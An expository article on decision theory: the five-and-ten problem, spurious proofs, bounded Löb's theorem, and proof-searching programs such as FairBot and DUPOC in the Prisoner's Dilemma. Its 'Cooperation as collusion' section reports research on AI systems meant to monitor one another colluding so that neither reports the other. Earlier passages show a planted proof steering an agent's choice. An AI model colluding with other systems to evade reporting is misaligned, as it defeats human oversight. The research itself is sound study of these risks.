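*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a later LessWrong post, also discusses the gap that the stars mark. It offers two ways to read the step "if it is provable that taking 5 brings 5 and taking 10 brings 0, then the agent takes 5" and objects to both.

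On the more natural reading, the agent stops at the first proof that ranks one bill above the other. The bad proof must then come before any proof that ranks the 10 higher, because such a proof would end the search. The agent would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier, and in general it can't. Alternatively, the agent searches only for that one bad statement. The step then holds, but the agent can only take the 5 or run forever, so its failure is not very interesting. According to the post, the argument may conflate "P is provable in the theory" with "this particular search finds a proof of P".

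The first complaint is correct for agents that stop at the first ranking, and it is much the same point as Benson-Tilsen's stars. But it does not apply to the agent in *Embedded Agency*, which acts early only on proofs that favour the 5. An honest proof that the 10 is better does not end the search, so however early it comes, it cannot prevent the agent from finding a spurious proof.

The second complaint does not quite fit either, since the agent looks for any of three pairs rather than one fixed statement, and returns 10 if it finds none of them. But the agent does share the lopsided design that the post objects to. A commenter on the post treated the five-and-ten problem as a test for decision algorithms and agreed that a breakdown is "not at all inevitable". The commenter added that an algorithm often has to be changed before the test can be run on it.

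Even the agent in *Embedded Agency* might still not find the proof, because its code has it search for only *some* time. Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but gives no limit on its length. If the proof is too long, the agent stops searching and takes the 10. The argument with the oracle does not settle what an agent with limited search time will do.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

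Critch closed much of this gap with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which he measures in characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that sets a length limit for each k. Suppose PA proves the following for every k:

*If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.*

Then, provided f grows fast enough, there is some threshold such that PA proves p(k) for every k above it.

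How fast f(k) must grow depends on how long a proof PA needs to show that another proof exists. If P has a proof of n characters, then PA can also prove "P has a proof of at most n characters", but this second proof may be longer. Critch writes E(n) for a bound on its length, and he requires the same bound to hold for reasoning about such proofs inside PA, as in D3. The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c.

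The logarithm comes from the length of k when written out. Critch assumes a proof system that uses binary numbers and allows abbreviations. In binary, k takes up about log k characters, and with abbreviations a proof need not repeat long expressions. A general proof that covers every k has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. For a limit of a million characters, k has about 20 binary digits.

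Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a proof system designed for easy checking. In that case f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is a very weak requirement. But if E grew exponentially, E(c log k) would be a power of k, and even a limit proportional to k would be too small.

Critch used the theorem to show that certain programs cooperate with each other, but it also applies to the five-and-ten agent. Let the agent search all proofs of up to k characters, and let p(k) be "the agent with limit k takes 5". Set f(k) to half of k. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters. A few more lines turn it into a proof that taking 5 brings 5 and taking 10 brings 0. The extra lines add a fixed number of characters, plus a multiple of the number of digits in k, because the agent's code contains k. For large enough k, the longer proof still fits within k characters.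 The agent finds it, or another proof that favours the 5, and takes the 5.

PA can carry out this reasoning for all sufficiently large k, which Critch notes is all the theorem requires. So if E grows slowly enough, every agent of this kind with a limit above some threshold takes the 5. The self-fulfilling proof fits well within the limit because it does not trace the agent's search line by line.

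This confirms Demski and Garrabrant's claim that the agent takes the 5 if it searches for long enough. An agent whose search limit is too small to reach any relevant proof takes the 10 by default, and so does better than one that can search a vast number of proofs.

The objection still partly holds, though. Critch proves that a threshold exists without calculating it, so the theorem isn't enough to predict what an agent with a particular limit will do. The limit may have to be very large before the spurious proof fits. The result also depends on the proof system, since a sufficiently inefficient proof encoding would break the condition on E.

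Bounded Löb does not show that the bad prediction gets proved for an agent that stops at the first proof ranking the two bills. To apply the theorem, PA must first prove that a short enough proof of "the agent takes 5" would make the agent take 5. This may not hold for such an agent, because it might already have found an even shorter proof and taken the 10. In the five-and-ten problem, the proof that correctly ranks the 10 higher is very short, since it depends on only two lines of the universe's code. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent that tries short proofs first will find this proof and take the 10.

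## What decides which prediction comes true: the order and source of proofs

The honest theorems in the five-and-ten problem are easy to prove, yet some agents still take the 5. Whether an agent does this depends on the order in which it looks at proofs, when it stops, and whether it finds the proofs itself or gets them from elsewhere.

### Waiting until the search is over

Slepnev's first agent finishes its search for proofs before it takes the action with the largest payoff. According to *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, this prevents absurd conclusions. If the agent could derive a contradiction from the assumption that it takes some action, it could also prove that the action has an arbitrarily high payoff, and so it would take that action.

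A commenter wrote out the argument for Newcomb's problem. Let x be the action that the agent returns and y the other one, and let Ux and Uy be the largest payoffs that the search finds for them. The agent returns the action with the largest payoff found, so Ux is at least as large as Uy. Suppose the search finds two different payoffs for y, say 1,000 and 5. The world returns only one number, so the two theorems together imply that the agent does not return y. From there, a line or two more proves that returning y brings any payoff, including one larger than Ux. That would make Uy larger than Ux, which is impossible, so the search finds only one payoff for y. It also finds only one for x, because the agent does return x, and a second payoff would make PA inconsistent. The theorems that give the problem's actual payoffs have short proofs, so the agent compares only 1,000,000 and 1,000.

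This argument needs the extra line or two to fit within the length limit, so the agent might still find a spurious theorem whose proof barely fits. That would do no harm if the agent also found the genuine theorem. An agent that found both 0 and 10 as payoffs for the ten-dollar bill would use the 10, because Slepnev's rule keeps only the largest number.

The guarantee assumes that PA is consistent, that the world is fair (only the agent's output matters), and that the limit on proof length is high enough to include the genuine proof about the best action. If the genuine proof about the 10 is too long and the one about the 5 is not, the agent takes the 5 without any spurious reasoning.

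The weak point is the limit on proof length, which Slepnev, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), called a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the universe program alone. Two worlds may give the same utility for every action while one of them needs far longer proofs. No program can calculate, for every statement, an upper bound on the length of its shortest PA proof, if it has one, because such a program would decide what is provable in PA, which is impossible. The designer therefore has to guess, and any guess will be too small for some worlds. A commenter under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) recalled that the versions with time limits came first, and that the agent was given an oracle mainly to remove the arbitrary limit.

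### Stopping early

Without a limit, a search through all proofs never ends, so an agent that waits for it to finish never acts. The agent needs another rule for stopping, and an obvious one is to stop once it has found a payoff for each action, as LaVictoire's naive decision theory does.

Slepnev warned in the same post that such an agent may find a "silly" counterfactual and stop before it reaches the serious one. Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take the 10. PA then also proves, for every payoff, that taking the 10 would bring that payoff. An agent that keeps searching would find a theorem that taking the 10 brings a million and would take it, so PA cannot have a short proof that this agent does not take the 10. An agent that stops early may find a payoff of 0 first, compare it with 5 and take the 5.

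Stopping early does not have to end badly, because the self-fulfilling argument needs PA to prove that the agent finds the bad theorem before the honest one, and PA often cannot. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post had run into the same difficulty in a case with a good outcome. In that case, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates once it has proved that cooperating brings 5 and defecting brings 2. People who trust PA can see that the agent will cooperate. PA cannot show this by the same reasoning, because if PA were inconsistent, the search might reach "if I defect, I get 42" before the honest theorem about defecting. Another commenter replied that the agent could check all the shorter proofs one by one to see whether any leads to a different action. This works even if PA is inconsistent, because the list is finite. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length,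 so the written-out check is far longer than the proofs it covers.

A reader of the 2011 post proposed a test for silly counterfactuals. "If P then Q" would count as silly if its shortest proof works by refuting P or proving Q outright. The reply was that someone could defeat the test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The reply added that any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on the exact order in which the agent goes through proofs, and "we have no idea how to talk formally about such things". Benson-Tilsen's 2014 paper gives a formal treatment of proof order for one simple kind of agent.

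### An agent whose search order is known

Benson-Tilsen considers an agent that chooses from a finite set of numbered actions. The universe assigns each action a fixed payoff, whichever agent takes it, and is *transparent*, which means that PA can prove the correct payoff for each action. For each action, the agent goes down a fixed list of possible payoffs, uses the oracle to check whether PA can prove each one, and stores the first that passes. Because the universe is transparent, some payoff always passes, even if the list is infinite. The agent then takes the action with the largest stored payoff, or the higher-numbered action if two are tied.

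For each action, the agent always stores either the true payoff, u, or the payoff it tests first, f. It stores u unless an earlier payoff on the list passes. If one does, PA proves two different payoffs for the same action, and therefore proves that the agent does not take it. PA then proves every possible payoff for the action, including f, and the agent stores f because it comes first on the list. The order of the rest of the list makes no difference.

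So if PA proves that the agent will not take an action, the agent stores f as that action's apparent value.

Three definitions use these numbers. Let one payoff *beat* another if it is larger, or if the two are equal and it belongs to the higher-numbered action. For two actions J and K:

- K is **above** J if u(K) beats u(J), so that K is really the better action, apart from ties.
- K **dominates** J if u(K) and f(K) both beat f(J).
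- K is **safe** if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates K.

Benson-Tilsen's theorem says that there is always exactly one safe action, and that the agent takes it.

### Why the agent takes the safe action

A proof that the agent does not take an action can fulfil itself when that action is dominated. Suppose that K dominates J and that PA proves the agent does not take J. The agent then stores f(J) for J and either f(K) or u(K) for K. Both possible values for K are greater than f(J), so the agent does not take J. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent does not take J. Since PA is sound, an agent of this kind never takes a dominated action.

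This proves that if the agent takes K, no action below K dominates it, which is half of the theorem. The other half is that K must dominate every action above it, and the proof has three steps.

First, the agent has stored u(K), because it really takes K and a sound theory proves only the true payoff for the action taken.

Second, let J be an action above K. If the agent had stored u(J), it would have beaten u(K) and the agent would not have taken K. So the agent must have stored f(J), and u(K) must beat f(J).

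Third, suppose that f(K) did not beat f(J), so that f(J) beat f(K). A proof that the agent does not take K would make it store f(K). It would still have f(J) stored for J, and PA can prove this too, because PA can prove that any provable statement is provable. The agent would then prefer J to K. PA can therefore prove that a proof that the agent does not take K would stop it from taking K, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent does not take K. Since PA is sound, this would have to be true, but the agent does take K. So f(K) beats f(J), and K dominates J.

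At most one action can be safe. If K is safe, no action above it is safe, because K dominates them all, and no action below it is safe, because none of them dominates K.

Benson-Tilsen also shows how to find the safe action without searching for proofs. An action K *defeats* an action J if K dominates J, or if K is above J and J does not dominate K. Of any two actions, one defeats the other, and if K defeats J and J defeats I, then K defeats I. One can therefore go through the actions once, keeping the winner of each comparison, and the agent takes the last winner.

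### The five-and-ten problem, case by case

Let taking the 5 be action 1 and taking the 10 be action 2, so that ties go to the 10. Their true payoffs are 5 and 10. The agent takes the 5 only if the 5 dominates the 10, which requires f(10) to be less than both 5 and f(5).

| First payoff tested for the 5 | First payoff tested for the 10 | Stored for the 5 | Stored for the 10 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
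| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Takes the 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Takes the 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | Takes the 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 | Takes the 10 |

The agent that tests 5 and 0 first is the one in Benson-Tilsen's nine-line derivation. A proof that it does not take the 10 makes the 10 look worthless, so the agent does not take it.

The agent that tests 0 first for both bills also acts on a self-fulfilling proof, but this one leads it to take the better bill. If PA proves that the agent does not take the 5, the agent stores 0 for the 5. It stores either 0 or 10 for the 10, and since ties go to the 10, it takes the 10 in both cases. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent does not take the 5. The 0 stored for the 5 is spurious, because taking the 5 would yield 5.

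If the first payoffs are 2 for the 5 and 3 for the other option, the same thing happens without a tie. Both payoffs are too low, but the 5's is lower, so the self-fulfilling proof is the one against the 5.

Testing 7 first for the 10 also protects the agent, although the universe never pays 7. If PA proved that the agent does not take the 10, the agent would store 7 for the 10. That is more than the 5 stored for the other bill, so the agent would take the 10, and PA would have proved something false. PA is sound, so no such proof exists. The test for 7 therefore fails, and the agent moves down its list until it stores the correct value, 10.

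The failures come from testing a pessimistic payoff first for a good action, but an agent that is even more pessimistic about the worse action still chooses correctly. The numbering of the actions can also matter, even though it doesn't affect the payoffs. If taking the 10 is action 1 instead, ties go to the 5, and the agent that tests 0 first for both bills takes the 5.

With more actions, the agent can end up with the worst one. Suppose it can also take a one-dollar bill, and the three bills are numbered from smallest to largest. The agent first tests the correct payoff of 1 for the one-dollar bill, and 0 for the other two. The one-dollar bill dominates both the 5 and the 10, because its true payoff and its first-tested payoff are both 1, which is more than 0. The agent therefore takes the 1. If it tests 3 first for the 5, the one-dollar bill no longer dominates the 5, and the agent takes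 the 5. It still stores 0 for the 10.

A designer who knew the payoffs could choose lists that avoid these problems, but would not need the agent. Benson-Tilsen also proves that the only order that guarantees the best action in every such universe is one that starts with the highest possible payoff.

The theorem completely settles the question of order, but only for an agent with an oracle and a list of payoffs to test. An ordinary program goes through proofs, usually from short to long, so which payoff it reaches first for an action depends on which proof is shorter, not on an order chosen beforehand. The agent may also not be the one searching for the proofs.

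### A proof from someone else

In the comments on his 2010 post, Slepnev suggested that a "listener" might be more realistic than an agent that searches through all proofs. A listener would accept proofs from outside sources, such as books on game theory. This is sensible because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. It also seems safe, since the agent can reject any proof that contains an error.

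In March 2012, LaVictoire suspected that an opponent could exploit an agent by planting the material for a spurious proof where the agent would look for it. Nesov doubted this in the discussion under *Decision Theories*, asking how anyone could construct a proof about an agent's behavior that the agent itself could read. The proof would have to describe the agent reading it, and the more the agent reads, the longer the proof has to be.

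Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, solved this problem. A proof P cannot contain statements about A(P), what the agent A does when it receives P, because the text of P would have to fit inside itself. But a second program, Q, can produce the proof. The proof then only has to mention the code of Q, which can be short however long its output is. In outline, the universe and the agent look like this:

```
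U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, of
        "A(Q())=a implies U()=u, and
         A(Q())≠a implies U()≤u":
            return a
    otherwise: decide in some other way
```

The agent takes an action a only if it finds a proof that a yields utility u and every other action yields at most u. For action 2, which yields 10, a legitimate proof of this kind follows directly from the code of U.

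Q instead looks for a proof of the statement X that action 1 is best, meaning that U returns 5 if A(Q()) is 1 and at most 5 otherwise. Q goes through all possible proofs in order and returns the first proof of X. X and Q refer to each other, so Slepnev writes them using quining.

X looks false, because the universe pays 10 for any action other than 1. But suppose that PA proves X. Then:

1. Q finds a proof of X and returns it.
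2. A checks the proof, finds that it is valid and has the right form, and returns 1.
3. U returns 5, which makes the first half of X true.
4. The second half of X is also true, because its "if" part, A(Q())≠1, is false.

So if X is provable, X is true. PA can prove this by following the code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves X. The search therefore succeeds, A returns 1, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10.

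The four steps don't assume that PA is consistent. They also don't require PA to prove anything about the order in which proofs are found, because Q ignores proofs of any other statement. The step from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it" is trivial for Q, but it is the difficult step for an agent that takes whatever theorem it finds first.

Checking the proof for errors would not have helped the agent, because the proof is valid, uses the axioms of PA and reaches a true conclusion. One reader asked whether the construction showed that the proof system could prove false statements, but withdrew the question after noticing that A makes the second half of X true by returning 1.

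In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov said Q is dangerous because it accepts only the spurious argument and the agent acts on what Q finds. An ordinary search would accept any proof that some action is best. He called Q's selectivity "motivated skepticism". He also drew a lesson for oracle AIs, which only answer questions, joking that someone who takes their proofs seriously could be argued into anything. Slepnev reached a similar conclusion, since a Q like this one would work for other actions too.

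Q is slow because it goes through all proofs in order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Slepnev asked whether a program could construct the proof directly instead, and said he had tried and failed. A commenter, gRR, sketched a way to assemble it from three parts. The first would prove that X holds if Q returns a valid proof of X, the second would prove that Q does return one, and the third would be X itself. Nobody in the discussion checked whether the details work. A later LessWrong post, *Pitfalls with Proofs*, discusses a similar fault in an agent that is vulnerable to a proof about what it does when someone shows it that proof.

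An anonymous reader objected that A does not follow UDT. UDT is supposed to choose among alternatives, and without saying what the other alternatives would lead to, whatever action the agent takes counts as the best one. This describes the failure fairly, but it is a weaker objection to the example, because Slepnev called the agent "UDT-ish" and meant it to show that an agent cannot safely act on just any valid proof.

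### When the honest proof is the longer one

Nobody would write Q by accident, so an agent that does its own searching might seem safe. LaVictoire considered whether a search might find the honest counterfactuals first, because they seem simpler. In the plain five-and-ten problem, an agent that tries short proofs first does find them first.

But it depends on the universe being easy to predict. Slepnev changed his example by adding a long, complicated computation to the branch that pays 10, so that the universe pays only after the computation finishes. The obvious non-spurious proof that action 2 is best then becomes much longer, because it has to follow the computation to its end. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length, because it shows that the agent does not take the other branch and so doesn't have to examine what happens there.

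A designer could therefore get a spurious proof without intending to. Suppose that, to save time, a proof-searching module starts with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. If it tries action 1 first, it may find the spurious proof. Demski and Garrabrant describe the same danger for an agent that tries short proofs first. They write that if someone replaces the universe with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, the shortest proof will bypass the complicated part and be spurious.

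Slepnev added that if the long computation ends with the universe returning 0 instead of 10, then action 1 is the best action. A non-spurious proof of this is also long, because it has to show that the other branch returns no more than 5. So the agent may well take the right action because of the spurious proof.

These comparisons show that a spurious proof can be shorter than the honest one, but they don't show that an agent doing its own search will always find the spurious one. For Q, it is easy to prove that the agent acts on a proof of X. For an agent that acts on the first proof that any action is best, PA must also prove that no proof in favour of another action comes earlier. Slepnev therefore said only that such a module "may" end up with a spurious proof.

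The comparison also weakens the idea that proof length could distinguish genuine conditionals from spurious ones. A commenter under *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) thought that short proofs capture part of what makes an argument natural, but pointed out that the next-shortest proof may be almost as short, so the difference would mean little. A later post, *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, argues against the idea with an explicit example.

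### A world that searches for proofs too

LaVictoire asked whether an opponent who controls only the world can fool an agent whose search is unbiased. If the agent goes through proofs from short to long and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best, could someone write a universe that makes a particular spurious proof come first? LaVictoire asked the same about an agent that uses an oracle to check statements one after another. Slepnev replied that he did not know.

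gRR tried several constructions for the agent that searches by length. In one of them, the universe searched for a proof of the misleading statement itself, and if it found one, it paid 5 for action 1 and nothing for anything else. gRR then noticed that this statement would be provable whatever the agent was like. The universe would always find the proof and always pay 5 and 0, so action 1 would really be the best choice and nobody would have been fooled.

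In the last version, the universe looks for a proof about the agent:

```
U():
    search for a proof that A()=1, up to a very large length N,
        using PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent"
    if the search finds one:
        return 5 if A()=1, otherwise 0
    if it finds none:
        return 10 if A()=2, otherwise 0
```

Here an agent that returns 1 does make a mistake. Any program that returns 2 gets 10, because a sound theory cannot prove that such a program returns 1. But to prove honestly that action 2 brings 10, the agent must show that the universe's search finds nothing, and gRR made N very large so that the agent could not find this proof.

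gRR claimed that the agent returns 1, and gave an eleven-step proof that ends with Löb's theorem. It has to exclude the possibility that the agent first finds a proof in favour of some other action. For this purpose, the second step claims that two statements contradict each other. One says that action 1 is better than the alternatives, and the other that some different action is at least as good as the rest. If the step held, the axiom that PA is consistent would guarantee that PA does not prove both.

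Slepnev objected that the two statements can both be true. They are material conditionals, so they do not exclude each other as real comparisons between actions would. If the agent returns 2 and gets 0, then "returning 1 brings 1, and anything else brings less than 1" is true, because the agent does not return 1 and gets less than 1. "Returning 2 brings 0, and anything else brings at most 0" is also true. The step fails even in the case gRR was aiming for. If the agent returns 1 and gets 5, then "returning 2 brings 5, and anything else brings at most 5" is true, because the agent does not return 2 and gets no more than 5.

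gRR did not answer this objection in the discussion. LaVictoire's *Decision Theories* nevertheless credits gRR with a proof that a game with malicious code can dupe naive decision theory. The eleven-step argument does not establish this. It may still be possible to trap an agent in this way, but a proof would have to show, without assuming what PA cannot prove, that the agent reaches the spurious argument before any other. Slepnev's Q never faces that problem, because it looks for only one statement.

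## The same mechanism producing a good result: programs that prove they will cooperate

Slepnev's program Q leads an agent to a bad choice because Q looks for a proof of just one statement and the agent acts on what Q finds. With a different statement, the same mechanism can lead to a good choice. In the best-known example, two programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each can prove that the other will.

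### Programs that read each other's code

The payoffs here are the ones given earlier for identical programs, with the first player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Since defecting always brings a player 1 more than cooperating, standard game theory predicts that both will defect if they play only once.

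This prediction can fail if the players submit programs that read each other's source code before choosing. A player who switches to a program that defects may then lose the other program's cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) discuss a simple program of this kind called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and neither programmer could do better by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it.

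But CliqueBot is so fragile that if one programmer renames a variable, the two programs defect against each other. The obvious way to simulate the opponent instead of comparing code doesn't work either, because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot": cooperate
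    otherwise: defect
```

FairBot needs a provability oracle because there is no limit on the length of the proof. No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will too, and PA is sound.

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, though this is less obvious because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy" is true exactly if PA proves it, so it is a Henkin sentence, like "the agent takes 5" in the five-and-ten problem. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it, so both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

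They also give a proof for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first". PA can then prove each of these steps:

1. If A is provable, the second program cooperates, so □A implies B.
2. If B is provable, the first program cooperates, so □B implies A.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately. By steps 1 and 2, both are true.
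4. "A and B" is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even search for proofs in different theories. One might use PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent" and the other PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". These theories contradict each other, but both prove everything PA proves, which is enough for the four steps.

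None of this reasoning mentions the payoffs. The programs would cooperate in the same way if the table paid them nothing for it.

### The mirror image

Suppose a designer finds FairBot too suspicious, because it defects whenever it lacks a proof. The designer might reverse it to give the opponent the benefit of the doubt:

```
MirrorBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent defects against MirrorBot": defect
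    otherwise: cooperate
```

Two MirrorBots defect against each other, even though MirrorBot looks kinder than FairBot and, because PA is sound, never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. If PA proves that MirrorBot defects against its copy, then MirrorBot finds the proof and defects. PA can prove this conditional from the code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that MirrorBot does defect against its copy.

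| Program | Searches for a proof that the opponent | If there is a proof | If there is no proof | Against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| MirrorBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect |

The argument is the same in both rows, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Each program takes one action if a proof exists and another if none does. As in the five-and-ten problem, Löb's theorem can show only that the program takes the first action. The designer decides the outcome by choosing which statement the program tries to prove.

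### Programs with a limited search

Neither program could run on a real computer, but versions with a limited search could. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the limited FairBot DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", and the limited MirrorBot CUPOD(k), for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Each searches all strings of up to k characters for a proof.

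The results use the bounded version of Löb's theorem and assume that the computation needed to verify a proof is proportional to its length. Two copies of DUPOC(k) then always cooperate when k is above some threshold, and two copies of CUPOD(k) always defect when k is above another threshold.

When the limit is too small for any relevant proof, the outcomes reverse, because each program falls back on its default. Two CUPODs get 2 each until the limit is large enough for them to find a proof, and then they get 1 each. A CUPOD with a limit of 10 characters cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects fits in 10 characters. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

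Critch and colleagues asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do. About 95% expected them to defect. People usually reasoned that a program would have to prove that the other proves that it proves, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. Löb's theorem avoids this regress by using a sentence that refers to itself.

Each of these programs looks for a proof of only one statement, so, unlike in Benson-Tilsen's agents, the search order affects how long a program takes but not what it does. Two DUPOCs would cooperate almost at once if the first string each tried were the right proof.

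Cooperation is also possible between programs that aren't fully predictable. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large enough limits, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

DUPOC also cooperates with many programs that are not copies of it. Critch proved this for opponents that cooperate with any program whose cooperation is easy enough to verify. DUPOC defects against an opponent whose code is too complex to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated.

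Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions may face a similar choice. An institution that cooperates only because it cannot predict its partner may start to defect when each can see how the other makes decisions. They advise such institutions to adopt DUPOC-like policies before becoming more transparent. The advice is plausible, but the theorems do not establish it, because they are about programs that search for formal proofs.

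### A symmetric proof system

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) turns the claim that logic favours neither action into a theorem. It adds two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof then gives another valid proof of the same length, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of two programs also swaps their actions.

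This settles what happens when DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k), which Critch and colleagues had left open. Each program is the other with cooperation and defection swapped, so by symmetry they must act differently. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0, whatever the limit k is. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome but could not use the symmetry argument, because their proof system did not guarantee that symmetry.

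Duclaux and colleagues call a statement like "DUPOC cooperates with its copy" a self-fulfilling hypothesis, because it is true only if the program finds a proof of it. They handle such statements with their own version of bounded Löb. It has the same form as Critch's, with a limit of k symbols, and also guarantees that the resulting proof fits within that limit. Two copies of DUPOC(k) therefore find the proof and cooperate if k is large enough.

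Critch and colleagues assumed that the work needed to verify a proof grows in proportion to the proof's length. The main improvement by Duclaux and colleagues is a proof that, in their system, this work grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. That bound is much weaker, but it is sufficient because the argument applies it only to proofs far shorter than k. At least in this system, the cooperation of two DUPOCs no longer depends on an unproved assumption about efficiency, although the value of the threshold is still unknown.

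The results were checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The formalisation is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the agents, but they still have to trust that the definitions express their intended meaning.

### When the outcome depends on a failed search

The method works less well when one program must prove that another program's search fails. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

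To cooperate with a copy of itself, PrudentBot has to prove that the copy defects against a program that always defects. The copy does defect, because PA has no proof that such a program cooperates. But PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, so PrudentBot makes this second check in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Two PrudentBots then cooperate.

A limited PrudentBot must prove, within its limit, that a search of about the same length fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that this requires a short proof that the system has no contradiction up to about that length. Whether such short proofs exist is an open problem. If they don't, two limited PrudentBots that use the same limit for both checks defect. The known results about two DUPOCs do not depend on this problem, because DUPOC cooperates when it finds a proof and doesn't need to show that another proof is missing.

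### Searching for an "if"

DUPOC tries to prove what its opponent will do. It does not ask what would follow from its own cooperation, which is what the proof-based agents in the earlier examples do. Critch and colleagues also studied two programs that search for conditionals:

- **CIMCIC** cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Otherwise it defects.
- **DIMCID** defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Otherwise it cooperates.

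For large enough limits, CIMCIC cooperates with a copy of itself and with DUPOC. When it plays an exact copy, the conditional has the form "if P then P", so cooperation does not need Löb's theorem.

Duclaux and colleagues show that DIMCID, which seems a sensible way to avoid exploitation, defects against every program when its limit is large enough. This includes a program that always cooperates. Critch and colleagues had set that case as an easy exercise and wrongly answered that both programs cooperate.

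Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Adding a few lines gives a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the "if" part is false. DIMCID would find this proof and defect. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by bounded Löb such a proof exists. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's code.

The conditional DIMCID acts on is a spurious counterfactual. The mistake happens to help DIMCID against a program that always cooperates, where it gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. But DUPOC defects in return, so both get 1, although DUPOC would have cooperated with a program that always cooperates. CIMCIC also searches for a material conditional, but a spurious proof cannot lead it to defect, because it defects only when it finds no proof.

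### Cooperation as collusion

Mutual cooperation is good for the two players, but not always for other people. Duclaux and colleagues point out that some proposals for controlling AI systems rely on one system to criticise or report on another. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would rather that neither reports than that both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating means colluding. Two DUPOCs would sustain the collusion, because a system that switched to reporting would lose the other's cooperation.

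To see how often this might happen, Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD. They found equilibria with full cooperation, with partial cooperation and with mutual defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common, and all these populations ended in full cooperation.

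Each program was then given only partial information about its opponent's code. It cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to opponents it would have cooperated with under full information. In one setting, the threshold was 80%. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, every simulated population reached full cooperation.

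The authors conclude that designers who want to prevent collusion should pay attention to what AI systems can learn about one another. The experiments support this for a small set of simple programs whose outcomes can be worked out in advance. The authors expect the same effect in large language models but did not test any.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

Some later constructions reach cooperation by a shorter route. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch used a result by James Payor, now called Payor's lemma:

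**If PA proves "□(□x implies x) implies x", then PA proves x.**

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it by letting x be "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy, in Critch's sense, if it cooperates whenever it can prove that it will. The lemma's assumption is that the group cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. PA then proves each of these lines:

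1. x implies (□x implies x). This holds for any x.
2. □x implies □(□x implies x), by D1 and D2 from line 1.
3. □(□x implies x) implies x. This is the assumption.
4. □x implies x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x implies x), by D1 from line 4.
6. x, from lines 5 and 3.

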